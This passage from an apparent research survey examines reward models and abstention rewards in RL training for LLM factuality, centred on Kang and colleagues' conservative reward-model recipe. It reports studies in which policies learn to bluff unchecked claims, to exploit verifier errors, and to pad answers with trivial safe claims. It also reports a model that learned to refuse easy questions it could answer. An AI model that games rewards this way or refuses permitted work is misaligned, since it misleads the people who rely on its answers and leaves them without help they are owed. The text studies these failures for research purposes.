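These results support the asymmetry, but models may not recover from wrong rejections as well when writing biographies. The models in these experiments recovered because they could express the same right answer in another form. If a reward model rejects a true claim because it has no information about the person, rewording the claim won't help. Egashira and colleagues note that a model can't learn anything in a domain where the verifier rejects everything. A reward model that gives every unfamiliar claim a low score is closer to this case. The policy wouldn't collapse, but it might never recover the lost details.

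Random errors produce a much smaller gap. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on code generation that held constant the quantity

$$J = 1 - (\text{false positive rate}) - (\text{false negative rate}),$$

which measures how much useful signal is left in the reward. At $J = 0.3$, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. The large differences appear when the policy can learn to trigger the errors, which is what the selection argument predicts.

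Not everyone accepts that overestimated rewards do more harm. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) cautions that its coding experiments don't establish that accepting wrong answers is inherently worse than rejecting correct ones. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) argues that wrong rejections are more harmful, because they push a model away from correct answers and can fall mostly on one language. However, the verifier in that study never accepted a wrong answer, so the study couldn't compare the two errors.

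*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical analysis, helps to explain when underrating matters. In its simplified setting, with a single prompt, an output generally gains probability only if its reward is above the policy's current average. Underrating an output that was already below average therefore changes little. Underrating a mediocre output can help, because the policy might otherwise settle on it and take a very long time to find anything better. Underrating does harm mainly when it affects the best output. In a biography, losing the reason the person is famous would matter, though losing one of many minor dates may not.

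Shang and colleagues also show that reward errors on outputs the policy almost never produces have little effect. This does not help much in factual work, because the false claims a policy tends to make are plausible ones that it already writes fairly often.

### Leaving a claim out has to pay

The whole argument fails if leaving a claim out earns no more than getting it wrong. Kang and colleagues tested this premise on short answers by training policies with two reward functions. For MMLU, they added a fifth option that meant declining to answer. Both functions gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, but declining earned −3 under one and 0 under the other. A blind guess among the four real options earns on average

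$$0.25 \times 2 + 0.75 \times (-3) = -1.75.$$

On average, a blind guess earns more than −3 but less than 0. As the questions became less familiar, the policies guessed more when declining earned −3 and declined more when it earned 0, as expected. The same pattern appeared on TriviaQA. Blind guesses there are almost always wrong, but when a wrong answer and declining both earn −3, even a tiny chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile.

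The rewards came from answer keys, so these experiments don't test reward models that make mistakes. Before reinforcement learning, Kang and colleagues had also trained the models to decline 50% of the time on MMLU and 40% of the time on TriviaQA, which made it easier for reinforcement learning to teach them when to decline. If a policy never declines, it never receives the reward for declining, so training can't reinforce that behavior, however high the reward is.

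In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison on larger sets of factual questions. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Their two-way reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". Their three-way reward differed only in giving 0 for declining. If a group contains only wrong answers and refusals, the two-way reward scores them all the same and the policy learns nothing from that group, while the three-way reward scores the refusals higher, so they are reinforced.

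Averaged over four benchmarks, with no documents to consult, the results were:

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None (prompt only) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None (prompt only) | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Two-way reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
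| Qwen 2.5 7B | Three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

Compared with the two-way reward, the three-way reward eliminated 7.5 wrong answers for every right answer lost with Llama, and 5.8 with Qwen. Most readers would accept that tradeoff, although Qwen lost about a third of its right answers.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining, this time giving Llama retrieved documents. With rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, the model declined 15%, 24% and 34% of the questions on one benchmark. They preferred 0 because it gave the highest score when the percentage of wrong answers was subtracted from the percentage of right ones. But that measure scores a refusal as 0. If a refusal counts as half a right answer, the +0.5 reward scores higher, 51.6 to 49.2.

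In theory, the reward for declining sets how confident a policy should be before it answers. *TIAR* (2026) calculates this threshold as 50% for the three-way reward. Raising the reward for declining from −1 to 0 should therefore move the threshold smoothly from 0% to 50%. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) tried five values in this range and found a sudden jump instead. The policies answered nearly everything at −1 and far less at −0.9, and further increases made little difference. So developers can make a policy more cautious this way, but they have little control over how cautious it becomes.

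### Learning to bluff and learning to stay silent

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied when a reward for unchecked claims teaches a model to bluff. In one task, a model had to say whether a program was correct. It earned $b$ for answering "correct", which the reward didn't check, and $r$ for answering "buggy" with an example that made the program fail. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always pays. If $p$ is the model's success rate at finding a working example, an honest attempt pays $pr$ on average, so honesty should survive when

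$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1.$$

Across tasks in logic, code and mathematics, no run above this threshold ended in collapse, which Bottman and Oblomkov define as honest answers on at most 20% of the relevant problems. Some runs slightly below it also avoided collapse, because the model got better at honest attempts before bluffing replaced them. To confirm this explanation, they compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the checker's average rate at the start of training. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five runs with the checker avoided collapse, while all nine with the lottery collapsed.

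If a reward model gives every unfamiliar claim the same default score, the policy gets no extra reward for making those claims more accurate, whether the default is high or low.

Rewarding cautious answers too much also causes problems. When honest attempts received three times the reward of bluffs on average, rewarding two code models for flagging bad programs also led them to call correct ones buggy. The models recognized 80% and 74% of correct programs before reinforcement learning, but only 45% and 52% after 100 training steps.

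Bottman and Oblomkov found a similar limit when the safe answer was "I don't know". They trained a small model on grade-school math problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. When the model answered, it was right 70% of the time. If $p$ is the probability of being right, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when $\lambda$ is below $p/(1-p)$, which is about 2.3 here. The model kept answering with a penalty of about 3, but with a penalty of about 9 it stopped almost entirely, including on problems it could have solved.

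*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly this can happen. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of easy and hard questions, with the same kind of reward. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering a set of 500 easy questions fell from 100% to below 1%. When the researchers forced it to answer, it still got 94–97% right. The hard questions caused the drop. When the researchers removed their effect on the reward signal, the model kept answering the easy ones.

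The KL penalty didn't prevent the collapse. Suppose the model answers a question with probability $\sigma(v)$, where $v$ is a number that training adjusts. For a single question, training changes $v$ at the rate

$$\sigma'(v)\,\big[m - \beta(v - v_0)\big],$$

where $m$ is the average score for answering and $v_0$ is the starting value of $v$. The bracket contains both the reward and the pull of the KL penalty toward the original model. The factor $\sigma'(v)$ multiplies both, and it approaches zero as the model stops answering. By the time the penalty is most needed, it has almost no effect. A larger model did eventually recover, but only after more than 6,000 steps.

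Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoided this outcome because its penalty was only 1 and its training questions may not have been hard enough to make refusing the better strategy. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that a direct penalty for declining answerable questions reduces needless refusals. The danger may be smaller for long answers, because a policy writing a biography can drop one claim and keep the next, whereas Che and colleagues' model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token. But nobody has tested whether low scores for unfamiliar claims also make a policy drop familiar ones.

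### When underestimates do more harm

The cost of an omission depends on what the answer is for. If a false claim does harm $w$ and a missing true claim does harm $u$, including a claim is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{w}{u + w}.$$

With $w = 3$ and $u = 2$, this gives a threshold of 0.6. A lawyer who might cite an invented case in court could set $w$ at ten times $u$, which raises the threshold to 0.91. A pharmacist who wants a list of possible drug interactions, and will check each one, might set $u$ at ten times $w$, which lowers it to 0.09. For the pharmacist, a reward model that underrates unfamiliar claims is more dangerous than one that overrates them.

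Wei and colleagues argue that in medicine and law a misleading answer can do far more harm than a refusal. This is often true, but a missing warning can also hurt a patient. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that errors in medical or legal work only cause harm once someone deploys the model. Training with rewards of +2 and −3 sets the same trade-off for every reader in advance.

The asymmetry can also reverse when most unfamiliar claims are true. Under the +2 and −3 scoring, a policy that leaves out all its unfamiliar claims gains 1.5 points per claim if 30% of them are true, but loses 1.0 per claim if 80% are. A share as high as 80% is most likely with facts that a model can guess, such as the nationality of someone with an Italian name.

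A high default score can therefore be accurate. For example, a default of 0.8 is correct if 80% of the policy's unfamiliar claims are true. It becomes harmful when the reward model learned it from the mostly true claims of a better-informed writer and then applies it to a policy that is guessing.

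## Making a reward model conservative through its training data

A reward model learns to give unfamiliar claims high scores by default when it trains on answers from a writer with more knowledge than the model has. Kang and colleagues avoid this by collecting the answers from the model they are about to train with reinforcement learning. That model's guesses about obscure people are mostly wrong. A fact-checker marks the errors, and the reward model learns to give such claims low scores.

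### The four steps

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the task. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to write biographies and plot summaries, with the opening sentence of each subject's Wikipedia article as the target. Showing the pretrained model a few worked examples can replace this step.
2. Give the resulting model, the sampler, a set of prompts and collect its responses.
3. Label the responses with ground-truth rewards. Kang and colleagues used FActScore for this, with their +2 and −3 scoring.
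4. Train a reward model on the labeled responses, starting from the same pretrained model as the sampler.

Suppose the pretrained model never learned which awards Eric Hacker won. When asked for his biography, the sampler guesses an award, and FActScore usually rejects it. The reward model starts from the same pretrained weights, so it has no information about Hacker's awards either. It can learn from many such examples only that these claims tend to be false, so by default it predicts the share of them that FActScore accepted.

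For comparison, Kang and colleagues trained a standard reward model on answers that GPT-3.5, a stronger model from OpenAI, gave to the same prompts. GPT-3.5 may well name the right award. FActScore then counts that claim as correct, even though a reward model built on Llama 2 7B can't verify it, and the reward model learns that claims it can't verify tend to be true.

Suppose 30% of the sampler's unfamiliar claims are true, compared with 80% of GPT-3.5's. Training with the conservative reward model then leads the policy to leave out its guesses, while training with the standard one leads it to add more.

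### Splitting the answer before judging it

Kang and colleagues built each reward model from two fine-tuned models. One splits a response into atomic claims, and the other predicts whether each claim is true. Both learned from FActScore's output. If $q_c$ is the predicted probability that claim $c$ is true, the expected reward for the response is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{c \in \mathcal{A}_y} (5q_c - 3).$$

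Scoring claims one at a time helps when a person is only partly familiar to the model. The claim that Hacker was a pitcher can get a high score while the claim about his award gets the default score. Kang and colleagues expect their method to work for a reward model that scores whole responses too, but the default would then apply to the whole biography. If every biography of Hacker got the same low score, training would not push the policy to leave out the award and keep the claim that he was a pitcher.

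Summing the claims' scores, rather than averaging them, also matters. In a later version of the recipe, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers per prompt from a pretrained Qwen2.5 model, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and trained a reward model from the same pretrained model. Their reward is the average of the claims' scores, so dropping any claim that scores below the average raises the reward. For example, dropping the last claim from an answer whose claims score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 raises the reward from 0.83 to 0.9. With Kang and colleagues' sum, that claim adds 0.5 to the reward, so the policy should keep it.

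When Li and colleagues used this average as the only factual reward for a 14-billion-parameter model, precision on questions drawn from Wikipedia rose from 43.5% to 72.4%. But recall, measured as the number of supported claims relative to a target of 32, fell from 0.66 to 0.37. They call the result over-conservative and add a second reward for covering a checklist of verified facts. The averaging probably explains part of the drop in recall.

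The recipe needs far fewer labels than reinforcement learning that fact-checks every response during training. At the rate Min and colleagues paid human checkers, labeling Kang and colleagues' 10,000 examples would cost $40,000 per task, a small fraction of the cost of checking every response. Li and colleagues used automatic checking and spent about 20 hours preparing their reward models and checklists. Each training step then took 212 seconds, compared with 1,141 seconds when FActScore was the reward, which saves about 26 hours over 100 steps.

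The default can only be as accurate as the labels. FActScore's automatic judges tend to accept claims they should reject. If 30% of the unfamiliar claims are true and the checker also accepts 10% of the false ones, the default rises from 0.30 to 0.37, which is still low enough for the policy to leave such claims out.

### What the sampler and the reward model know

According to Kang and colleagues, the recipe works because the sampler and the reward model share a knowledge base. It would still work if the reward model's knowledge base covered more than the sampler's. The reward model could then identify some of the sampler's false claims, and the claims it still couldn't assess would be guesses by the sampler. A problem arises when the sampler's knowledge base includes facts that the reward model's lacks, because the sampler's true claims about those facts then raise the default, just as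 GPT-3.5's do.

Models seem to recognize more than they can produce. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models with seven to nine billion parameters about 1,700 facts that are hard to guess, such as people's spouses and musicians' record labels. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and trained a simple classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activations. They measured knowledge by how often a right answer ranked above a wrong one. The classifier scored 40% higher on average than the best method based on the model's output probabilities, though only 14% higher for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer first though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

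Li and colleagues' reward models also seem to draw mainly on knowledge from pretraining. On a test set with equal numbers of true and false claims, their 14-billion-parameter reward model judged 83% of claims correctly, while the pretrained model it was trained from judged 81% correctly with only a few worked examples in its prompt. Training on hundreds of thousands of checked claims therefore improved accuracy only slightly.

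Fine-tuning the sampler can give it knowledge that the reward model lacks. For biographies, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned the sampler on 104,539 examples from Wikipedia but started the reward model from the pretrained weights. If the sampler memorized some of those facts, it could make true claims that the reward model can't verify. The effect is probably small, because models are slow to learn unfamiliar facts from fine-tuning. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by prompting the pretrained model with worked examples.

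### How many of the unfamiliar claims are false

The default only has to stay below the 0.6 threshold for including a claim, so the recipe works as long as fewer than 60% of the sampler's unfamiliar claims are true. Kang and colleagues' sampler probably met this condition easily, since fewer than half of the fine-tuned model's claims were true even across familiar and unfamiliar prompts combined.

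Stronger models and more general prompts produce fewer contradicted claims for each supported one. Li and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model produced 551,849 claims that Wikipedia supported and 26,392 that it contradicted, a ratio of about 21 to 1. The ratio was 35 to 1 for everyday questions that people had asked online and 7 to 1 for questions built from Wikipedia articles. For a seven-billion-parameter model, the ratio on the Wikipedia questions was just under 4 to 1.

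These counts include familiar claims, so they don't show that most unfamiliar claims are true. They also exclude 114,808 claims from the 14-billion-parameter model that Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted. Many invented details about obscure subjects probably belong to this group, because Wikipedia rarely lists, for example, the awards a person did not win. FActScore counts such claims as unsupported, but Li and colleagues left them out of the reward model's training data, which may have removed many examples that would have lowered the reward model's default.

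On the other hand, Li and colleagues rebalanced the remaining data to two true claims for every false one, because false claims were scarce. Rebalancing probably made the reward model more conservative. For the 14-billion-parameter model, it cut the ratio of true to false claims by a factor of about ten. If half of the unfamiliar claims were true before rebalancing, about 9% would be true afterwards, and the default score would fall from 0.5 to 0.09. The scores of familiar claims would fall much less, for example from 0.99 to about 0.9. Developers whose sampler is too accurate to produce a low default could rebalance deliberately, although nobody has measured how this changes the scores of unfamiliar claims.

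### As the policy changes

The labels describe the sampler's claims, but the policy starts to move away from the sampler as soon as reinforcement learning begins. Kang and colleagues used a tight clipping range of 0.005 to limit each round of training and a KL coefficient of 0.5, but the policy could still move far. Dropping a claim that the reward model rates as certainly false raises the reward by 3 points. With that coefficient, and if the rewards aren't rescaled, the gain outweighs the KL penalty until the shorter answer is about 400 times as likely as it was at the start.

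Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyze what this does to a reward model. A reward model that can't represent the true reward exactly has to compromise, and the best compromise for the original model's responses generally isn't the best one for the current policy's. More labels of the original responses don't fix this. Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old labels from time to time, giving each response $y$ more weight if the current policy is more likely to write it. For responses with individual labels, the weight would be

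$$w(x,y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_1$ is the model that wrote the responses. Ackermann and colleagues improved on standard training this way in summarization and chatbot tasks, without any new labels. But weighting can't help with a kind of claim that the original model almost never made, because the data contain few or no examples to weight.

Splitting answers into claims should reduce the problem. During Li and colleagues' training, responses grew from about 100 tokens to about 700, which could make a reward model that scores whole responses much less accurate. The added length wouldn't affect a model that scores one short claim at a time.

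It is harder to deal with how the policy selects claims. As it drops low-scoring claims, the false claims that remain are increasingly ones the reward model overrates, such as common misconceptions. The policy can also add safe but useless claims, since every true statement earns +2 whether or not it belongs in the answer. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained models with five published methods. One method rewards any supported claim, relevant or not, and 36% of the biographies generated after training with it contained irrelevant claims.

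Developers could retrain the reward model on the current policy's answers. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports that adapting a reward model to the latest policy's responses during PPO gives better supervision. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) improves the policy and the reward model together for the same reason.

Fresh samples, however, could raise a conservative reward model's low default. Suppose a policy has learned to make unfamiliar claims only when they are easy to guess, such as the nationality of someone with an Italian name, and 80% of these claims are true. A reward model trained only on this policy's answers will learn a default of 0.8. It may then reward guesses about awards again, because the policy has stopped making them and the new data contain no examples of wrong ones. Ackermann and colleagues' weighting could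 have the same effect, since it gives little weight to false claims the policy no longer makes. Keeping the original samples in the training data at full weight should prevent this, but these studies didn't test either possibility on factual claims.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results for keeping the reward model fixed. They had Google's Gemma 3 12B write long answers, labeled its claims with a stronger model that could search the web, and trained small classifiers called probes to predict the labels from Gemma's activations. They then used other probes, trained similarly, to reward the policy for retracting or correcting claims that looked false. After 360 training steps, the policy made 10% fewer false claims even when nothing prompted it to correct itself, and it made almost as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with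 63.6). The reward probes identified good corrections equally well from the trained policy's activations and from the original model's. However, Prasad and colleagues rewarded the policy for fixing claims, and penalizing every doubtful claim instead might push it harder to say less.

### Other model families and retrieval

Using a reward model from another family should be safe if its knowledge covers the relevant subjects at least as well as the sampler's. A larger model could check more of the policy's claims, and those it couldn't check would still be mostly bad guesses. A smaller model, or one with different gaps in its knowledge, would have to score many true claims that it couldn't verify, so its default score for unverified claims would rise.

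Two results on other tasks suggest that knowledge isn't the only consideration. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO and tested it on nine general tasks. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model started from a different fine-tuned model than the policy, even though both descended from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 model. In contrast, the reward model in *AgentRM* (2025) was trained only on samples from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, but it also improved a Qwen model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Those models were acting as agents, carrying out tasks step by step, which may depend less on obscure facts than writing a biography does.

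Retrieval can undermine the recipe if only the policy has access to it. A policy that looks up Eric Hacker will write mostly true claims that the reward model can't verify, and the reward model will learn to give such claims a high score by default. When the search later finds nothing and the policy guesses, the guesses will score well. Showing the reward model the same retrieved passages should prevent this, because it could then learn a separate default score for claims that aren't in the passages, most of which would be guesses.

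### Low labels or matched samples

Kang and colleagues' recipe doesn't guarantee that a reward model will avoid overestimates. If 30% of the sampler's unfamiliar claims are true, the default score is 0.3, which is also how often the policy's unfamiliar claims are true when reinforcement learning begins. That score is right on average, but too high for every false claim and too low for every true one. A lower bound on the average would have to be below 0.3. The recipe makes the reward model conservative compared with one trained on GPT-3.5's answers, but it leaves no margin of safety against a policy that learns to make overrated claims.

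Kang and colleagues tested both reward models on new answers from the fine-tuned Llama model. The standard reward model greatly overestimated the rewards for unfamiliar subjects, but the conservative one did not. Testing on this model's answers was sensible because the policy starts out writing similar ones. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) similarly warns that accuracy on other models' outputs can be misleading, because a reward model scores only the policy's outputs during reinforcement learning.

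But the test can't show why the conservative model did better. Its training answers came from Llama 2 7B, while the standard model's came from GPT-3.5 and may mention different facts and contain different kinds of mistakes. A reward model usually does better on answers that resemble its training data, whatever its default is. The multiple-choice experiment with reward models showed that labels alone can change the default, but Kang and colleagues didn't train a policy with those reward models.

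Two more reward models would separate the explanations:

| Source of the answers | Unfamiliar claims mostly false | Unfamiliar claims mostly true |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Conservative model (tested) | Remove false unfamiliar claims (untested) |
| GPT-3.5 | Remove true unfamiliar claims (untested) | Standard model (tested) |

The prompts, the familiar claims and the total number of claims should be the same for all four. Removing claims is better than changing their labels, because false labels could damage what the reward model does know. Researchers could identify the unfamiliar claims by questioning the pretrained model about each one, as Becker and colleagues did. If low labels matter more than matched samples, the GPT-3.5 model with mostly false unfamiliar claims should train about as good a policy as the conservative model does. If matched samples matter more, the policy trained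 with the Llama model with mostly true unfamiliar claims should come closer to the conservative model's policy.

A third source of answers would make the test stronger. For factual claims, a useful source would be a model from another family that is wrong about as often as Llama 2 7B, since its answers would combine low labels with unmatched samples. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) used a third source to study direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The study trained Zephyr-7B on answers from an unrelated Llama model to separate the effects of the answers' quality and diversity from the effect of who wrote them. It also found that Phi-2 got worse when trained on its own answers, so matched samples aren't always an advantage.

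Researchers could also check this without any new training by scoring new GPT-3.5 answers with the two existing reward models. If the conservative model has learned a low default, it should underestimate the many true claims about unfamiliar subjects.

Later work hasn't settled whether low labels are enough or the samples have to match the model being trained. Li and colleagues and Prasad and colleagues trained their reward models only on the original model's own answers, with no comparison model trained on another writer's. Amatya and colleagues reproduced five methods, but not Kang and colleagues'. If low labels are enough, developers could take an existing set of checked answers and discard the true claims that their reward model can't verify. Otherwise, they will need newly labeled answers for every model they train.

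## The biography and plot experiments

Kang and colleagues ran the only direct comparison of policies trained with conservative and standard reward models. The conservative reward model led to far fewer false claims, and about as many true ones, in short answers about people, books and films.

### Tasks and training

In one task the policy wrote biographies, and in the other it summarized the plots of books and films. The prompts were "Write a biography for" followed by a person's name, and "What is the premise of" followed by a title. The names and titles came from WikiBios and WikiPlots, two collections of Wikipedia entries. The biography task had 104,539 training prompts and 5,000 test prompts, and the plot task had 10,000 training prompts and 4,795 test prompts.

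Kang and colleagues trained three policies for each task, all from Llama 2 7B. They trained the first with SFT alone, using the first sentence of the Wikipedia entry as the target. The other two started from that SFT model and were trained further with PPO, one with the standard reward model and one with the conservative one. The two PPO runs used the same prompts and settings, including a KL coefficient of 0.5. The standard reward model was trained on GPT-3.5's answers and the conservative one on Llama 2 7B's, with the same +2 and −3 scoring.

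All the training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and learns a small correction to them. A weight matrix $W$ becomes

$$W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. Here $r$ and $\alpha$ were both 16. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a common size in Llama 2 7B, training then adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This kept the experiments cheap. Each one ran on between one and six A100 graphics processors and took two days at most. LoRA may also have helped the recipe itself, which needs the sampler and the reward model to know the same things. A small correction leaves the sampler less room to store new facts from 104,539 biographies.

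### Predicted and true rewards

Kang and colleagues first tested the reward models on new answers from the SFT model, using FActScore's labels as the true rewards. As subjects became less familiar, the standard reward model's predictions rose far above the true rewards, while the conservative model's did not.

Suppose a sentence about an obscure person makes five claims, two of which are true. Its true reward is $2 \times 2 - 3 \times 3 = -5$. A reward model that gives each claim an 80% chance of being true predicts +5, while one that gives each claim a 40% chance correctly predicts −5.

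This overestimate is harmful because it grows with every guess the policy adds. If it were the same for every answer to a prompt, it would not matter, because PPO only reinforces answers that score above the expected reward.

The averages don't show whether the conservative model could tell true claims from false ones when the subject was unfamiliar. In the example, the model that gave each of the five claims a 40% probability got the total right without distinguishing the true claims from the false ones. A policy trained with such a model can learn to guess less often, but it can't learn which guesses to keep.

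### The share of true claims

The 2024 version of the paper gives the average share of true claims for each policy:

| Task | Training | True claims | False claims per true claim | True reward per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | SFT only | 47% | 1.13 | −0.65 |
| Biographies | Standard reward model | 53% | 0.89 | −0.35 |
| Biographies | Conservative reward model | 64% | 0.56 | +0.20 |
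| Plots | SFT only | 45% | 1.22 | −0.75 |
| Plots | Standard reward model | 54% | 0.85 | −0.30 |
| Plots | Conservative reward model | 80% | 0.25 | +1.00 |

The last two columns are calculated from the percentages. They are approximate because averaging over answers weights short and long answers equally. In the 2025 version, Kang and colleagues dropped the percentages and reported the results only as curves.

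The conservative reward model beat the standard one by 11 points on biographies and 26 on plots. With about 5,000 test prompts per task, the standard error of each percentage is at most 0.7 points, so the choice of test prompts can't explain these gaps. But reinforcement learning results also vary between training runs, and Kang and colleagues don't report repeated runs.

Even training with the standard reward model improved on SFT alone, by six points on biographies and nine on plots, so a reward model that overrates unfamiliar claims can be useful if it penalizes the mistakes it does detect. But the resulting policy still made claims that lost points on average under the true scoring, and an empty answer, worth 0, would have scored higher.

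The conservative policy's average of 64% on biographies is less impressive than it looks, because the policy was probably still making plenty of claims that it should have left out. A policy that made only the claims worth including, those with more than a 60% chance of being true, would average well above 60%, since many of its claims would be familiar and almost certainly true. The reward model may have overrated some of the unwarranted claims. The format may be another reason, since the opening sentence of a Wikipedia biography nearly always gives a nationality and an occupation. A policy trained on 104,539 such sentences may supply both even when it has not learned them for that person.

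### How many claims the policies made

Kang and colleagues also plotted the average number of true and false claims per answer at each level of unfamiliarity. These counts show whether the policies simply said less, which the percentages don't. As subjects became less familiar, the SFT policy made fewer true claims and more false ones. The policy trained with the conservative reward model made at least as many true claims as the SFT policy and far fewer false ones. The two policies trained by reinforcement learning made about the same number of true claims, but the one trained with the conservative reward model made far fewer false ones.

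If those two policies made the same number of true claims, the percentages imply that the one trained with the conservative reward model made about 37% fewer false claims in biographies and 71% fewer in plots than the one trained with the standard reward model.

The steady number of true claims is surprising. Some doubtful claims are true, so a policy that only drops doubtful claims should lose some true ones. To keep the number steady, the policy must also have added true claims or replaced specific claims with vaguer ones that were more likely to be true.

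Another odd result is that the conservative reward model reduced false claims at every level of unfamiliarity. If the benefit came only from a lower default score, the two reward models should have produced policies that perform similarly on the most familiar subjects, where neither reward model relies much on its default. The confound in the design may explain this, because the conservative model had trained on answers like the ones it had to score, which could have helped it on familiar subjects too. Another possible explanation is that the unfamiliarity score is rough. It counts the false claims in just two answers from the pretrained model, so an unfamiliar subject can score 0 by chance.

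### Three pairs of answers

Kang and colleagues published answers to three plot prompts, which give some idea of what the policies had learned. The least familiar title was *Sam and Friends*, with a score of 6. The SFT policy described Sam as a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. It was actually Jim Henson's first television puppet show, and Sam was a human character. The policy trained with the conservative reward model called it "a series of short films featuring puppets", which correctly mentions the puppets, though "short films" is wrong, or at best loose, for a television show.

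The SFT answer makes about eight claims (that Sam is a dog, that he is yellow, that his owner is called Jimmy and so on), all false, for a true reward of about −24. The other answer makes perhaps two true claims and one false one, for a reward of +1.

*The Whales of August*, a 1987 film with Lillian Gish and Bette Davis, had a score of 3. The SFT policy named the two sisters Sarah and Susanna, but Davis's character is Libby. The other policy wrote only that two elderly sisters live together in Maine. This avoided the mistake but also left out a true detail from the SFT answer, that Gish plays Sarah. For *The Hobbit: An Unexpected Journey*, which had a score of 0, both answers were accurate and about equally detailed.

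For the two less familiar titles, the answers from the policy trained with the conservative reward model begin by describing the work as "a story about" or "a series of" something. This wording makes it easy to produce safe claims. For example, "*The Whales of August* is a story" is almost certainly true and may earn +2 even though it is uninformative.

That could partly explain why plots improved so much more than biographies. The first sentence of a biography consists mostly of dates, places and occupations, which have fewer safe substitutes. Three examples can't show how common the pattern was. Kang and colleagues also counted true and false claims without asking readers which answers they found more useful. Reading that *Sam and Friends* has puppets is better than reading about a made-up dog, but it tells the reader little about the show's premise.

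### One checker for training and testing

The experiments used FActScore both to label the reward models' training data and to evaluate the finished policies. This would not undermine the comparison if FActScore's mistakes were random. For example, if it marked a random 10% of false claims as true, the measured 64% and 53% for biographies would correspond to actual shares of about 60% and 48%, and the gap between the two reward models would be slightly larger than measured.

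But FActScore's mistakes are systematic. Its automatic judges tended to accept claims that fit a strong association, such as between Samuel Oboh's name and Nigeria. A reward model trained on those labels can learn to accept the same claims. The policy then learns to make more of them, and FActScore counts them as true in the final evaluation. The conservative reward model had more opportunity to learn the mistakes that mattered, because it was trained on FActScore's labels for Llama's own claims, while the standard model was trained on labels for GPT-3.5's. Some of the gap between the policies could therefore come from the conservative model predicting FActScore better, including its errors.

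The opposite mistake, rejecting true claims, may be more common. In a study of other training methods, Amatya and colleagues checked claims from biographies with a web search and then checked them again against the person's Wikipedia article. For methods that produced long answers, the second check lowered precision by about 20 points and changed which methods scored highest. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that the web search had supported. Two of the researchers labeled 300 claims by hand. Where their labels agreed, the web-based checker was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected.

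Kang and colleagues call the claims that FActScore rejects "false facts", but some of them are probably true statements that Wikipedia doesn't contain. A policy trained on these labels learns partly to tell the truth and partly to make the kinds of claims found in Wikipedia. Switching to another source might lower all three policies' scores by a similar amount and so preserve the differences between them. But switching sources changed the ranking of the methods that Amatya and colleagues tested, so the differences here might change too, especially the 11-point gap on biographies. The 26-point gap on plots is more likely to remain.

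People could answer much of this objection by labeling a few hundred claims from each policy. They would need to use sources other than Wikipedia and not know which policy made each claim.

### One-sentence answers

Kang and colleagues present these as long-form tasks, but the SFT targets and all the published answers were single sentences. Language models ordinarily write much longer biographies. Amatya and colleagues collected biographies from Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size as Kang and colleagues' model but a year newer, and these contained about 28 claims on average.

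Longer answers could change the results. Claims tend to be less accurate later in an answer, an effect that one-sentence answers are too short to show. A longer answer also gives the policy more room to add safe but trivial remarks. In these experiments, the KL penalty and the habit of stopping after one sentence probably limited such padding.

Longer answers also mix familiar and unfamiliar material more often. Kang and colleagues list this partial familiarity as one of two limitations of their work. The other is that they trained each model for one narrow application, and they suggest extending the method to more general prompts. Every prompt in these experiments asked for the same kind of answer in the same words. A general assistant has to decide from the question how much detail to give, but a fixed reward for each true claim is the same however much detail the question calls for.

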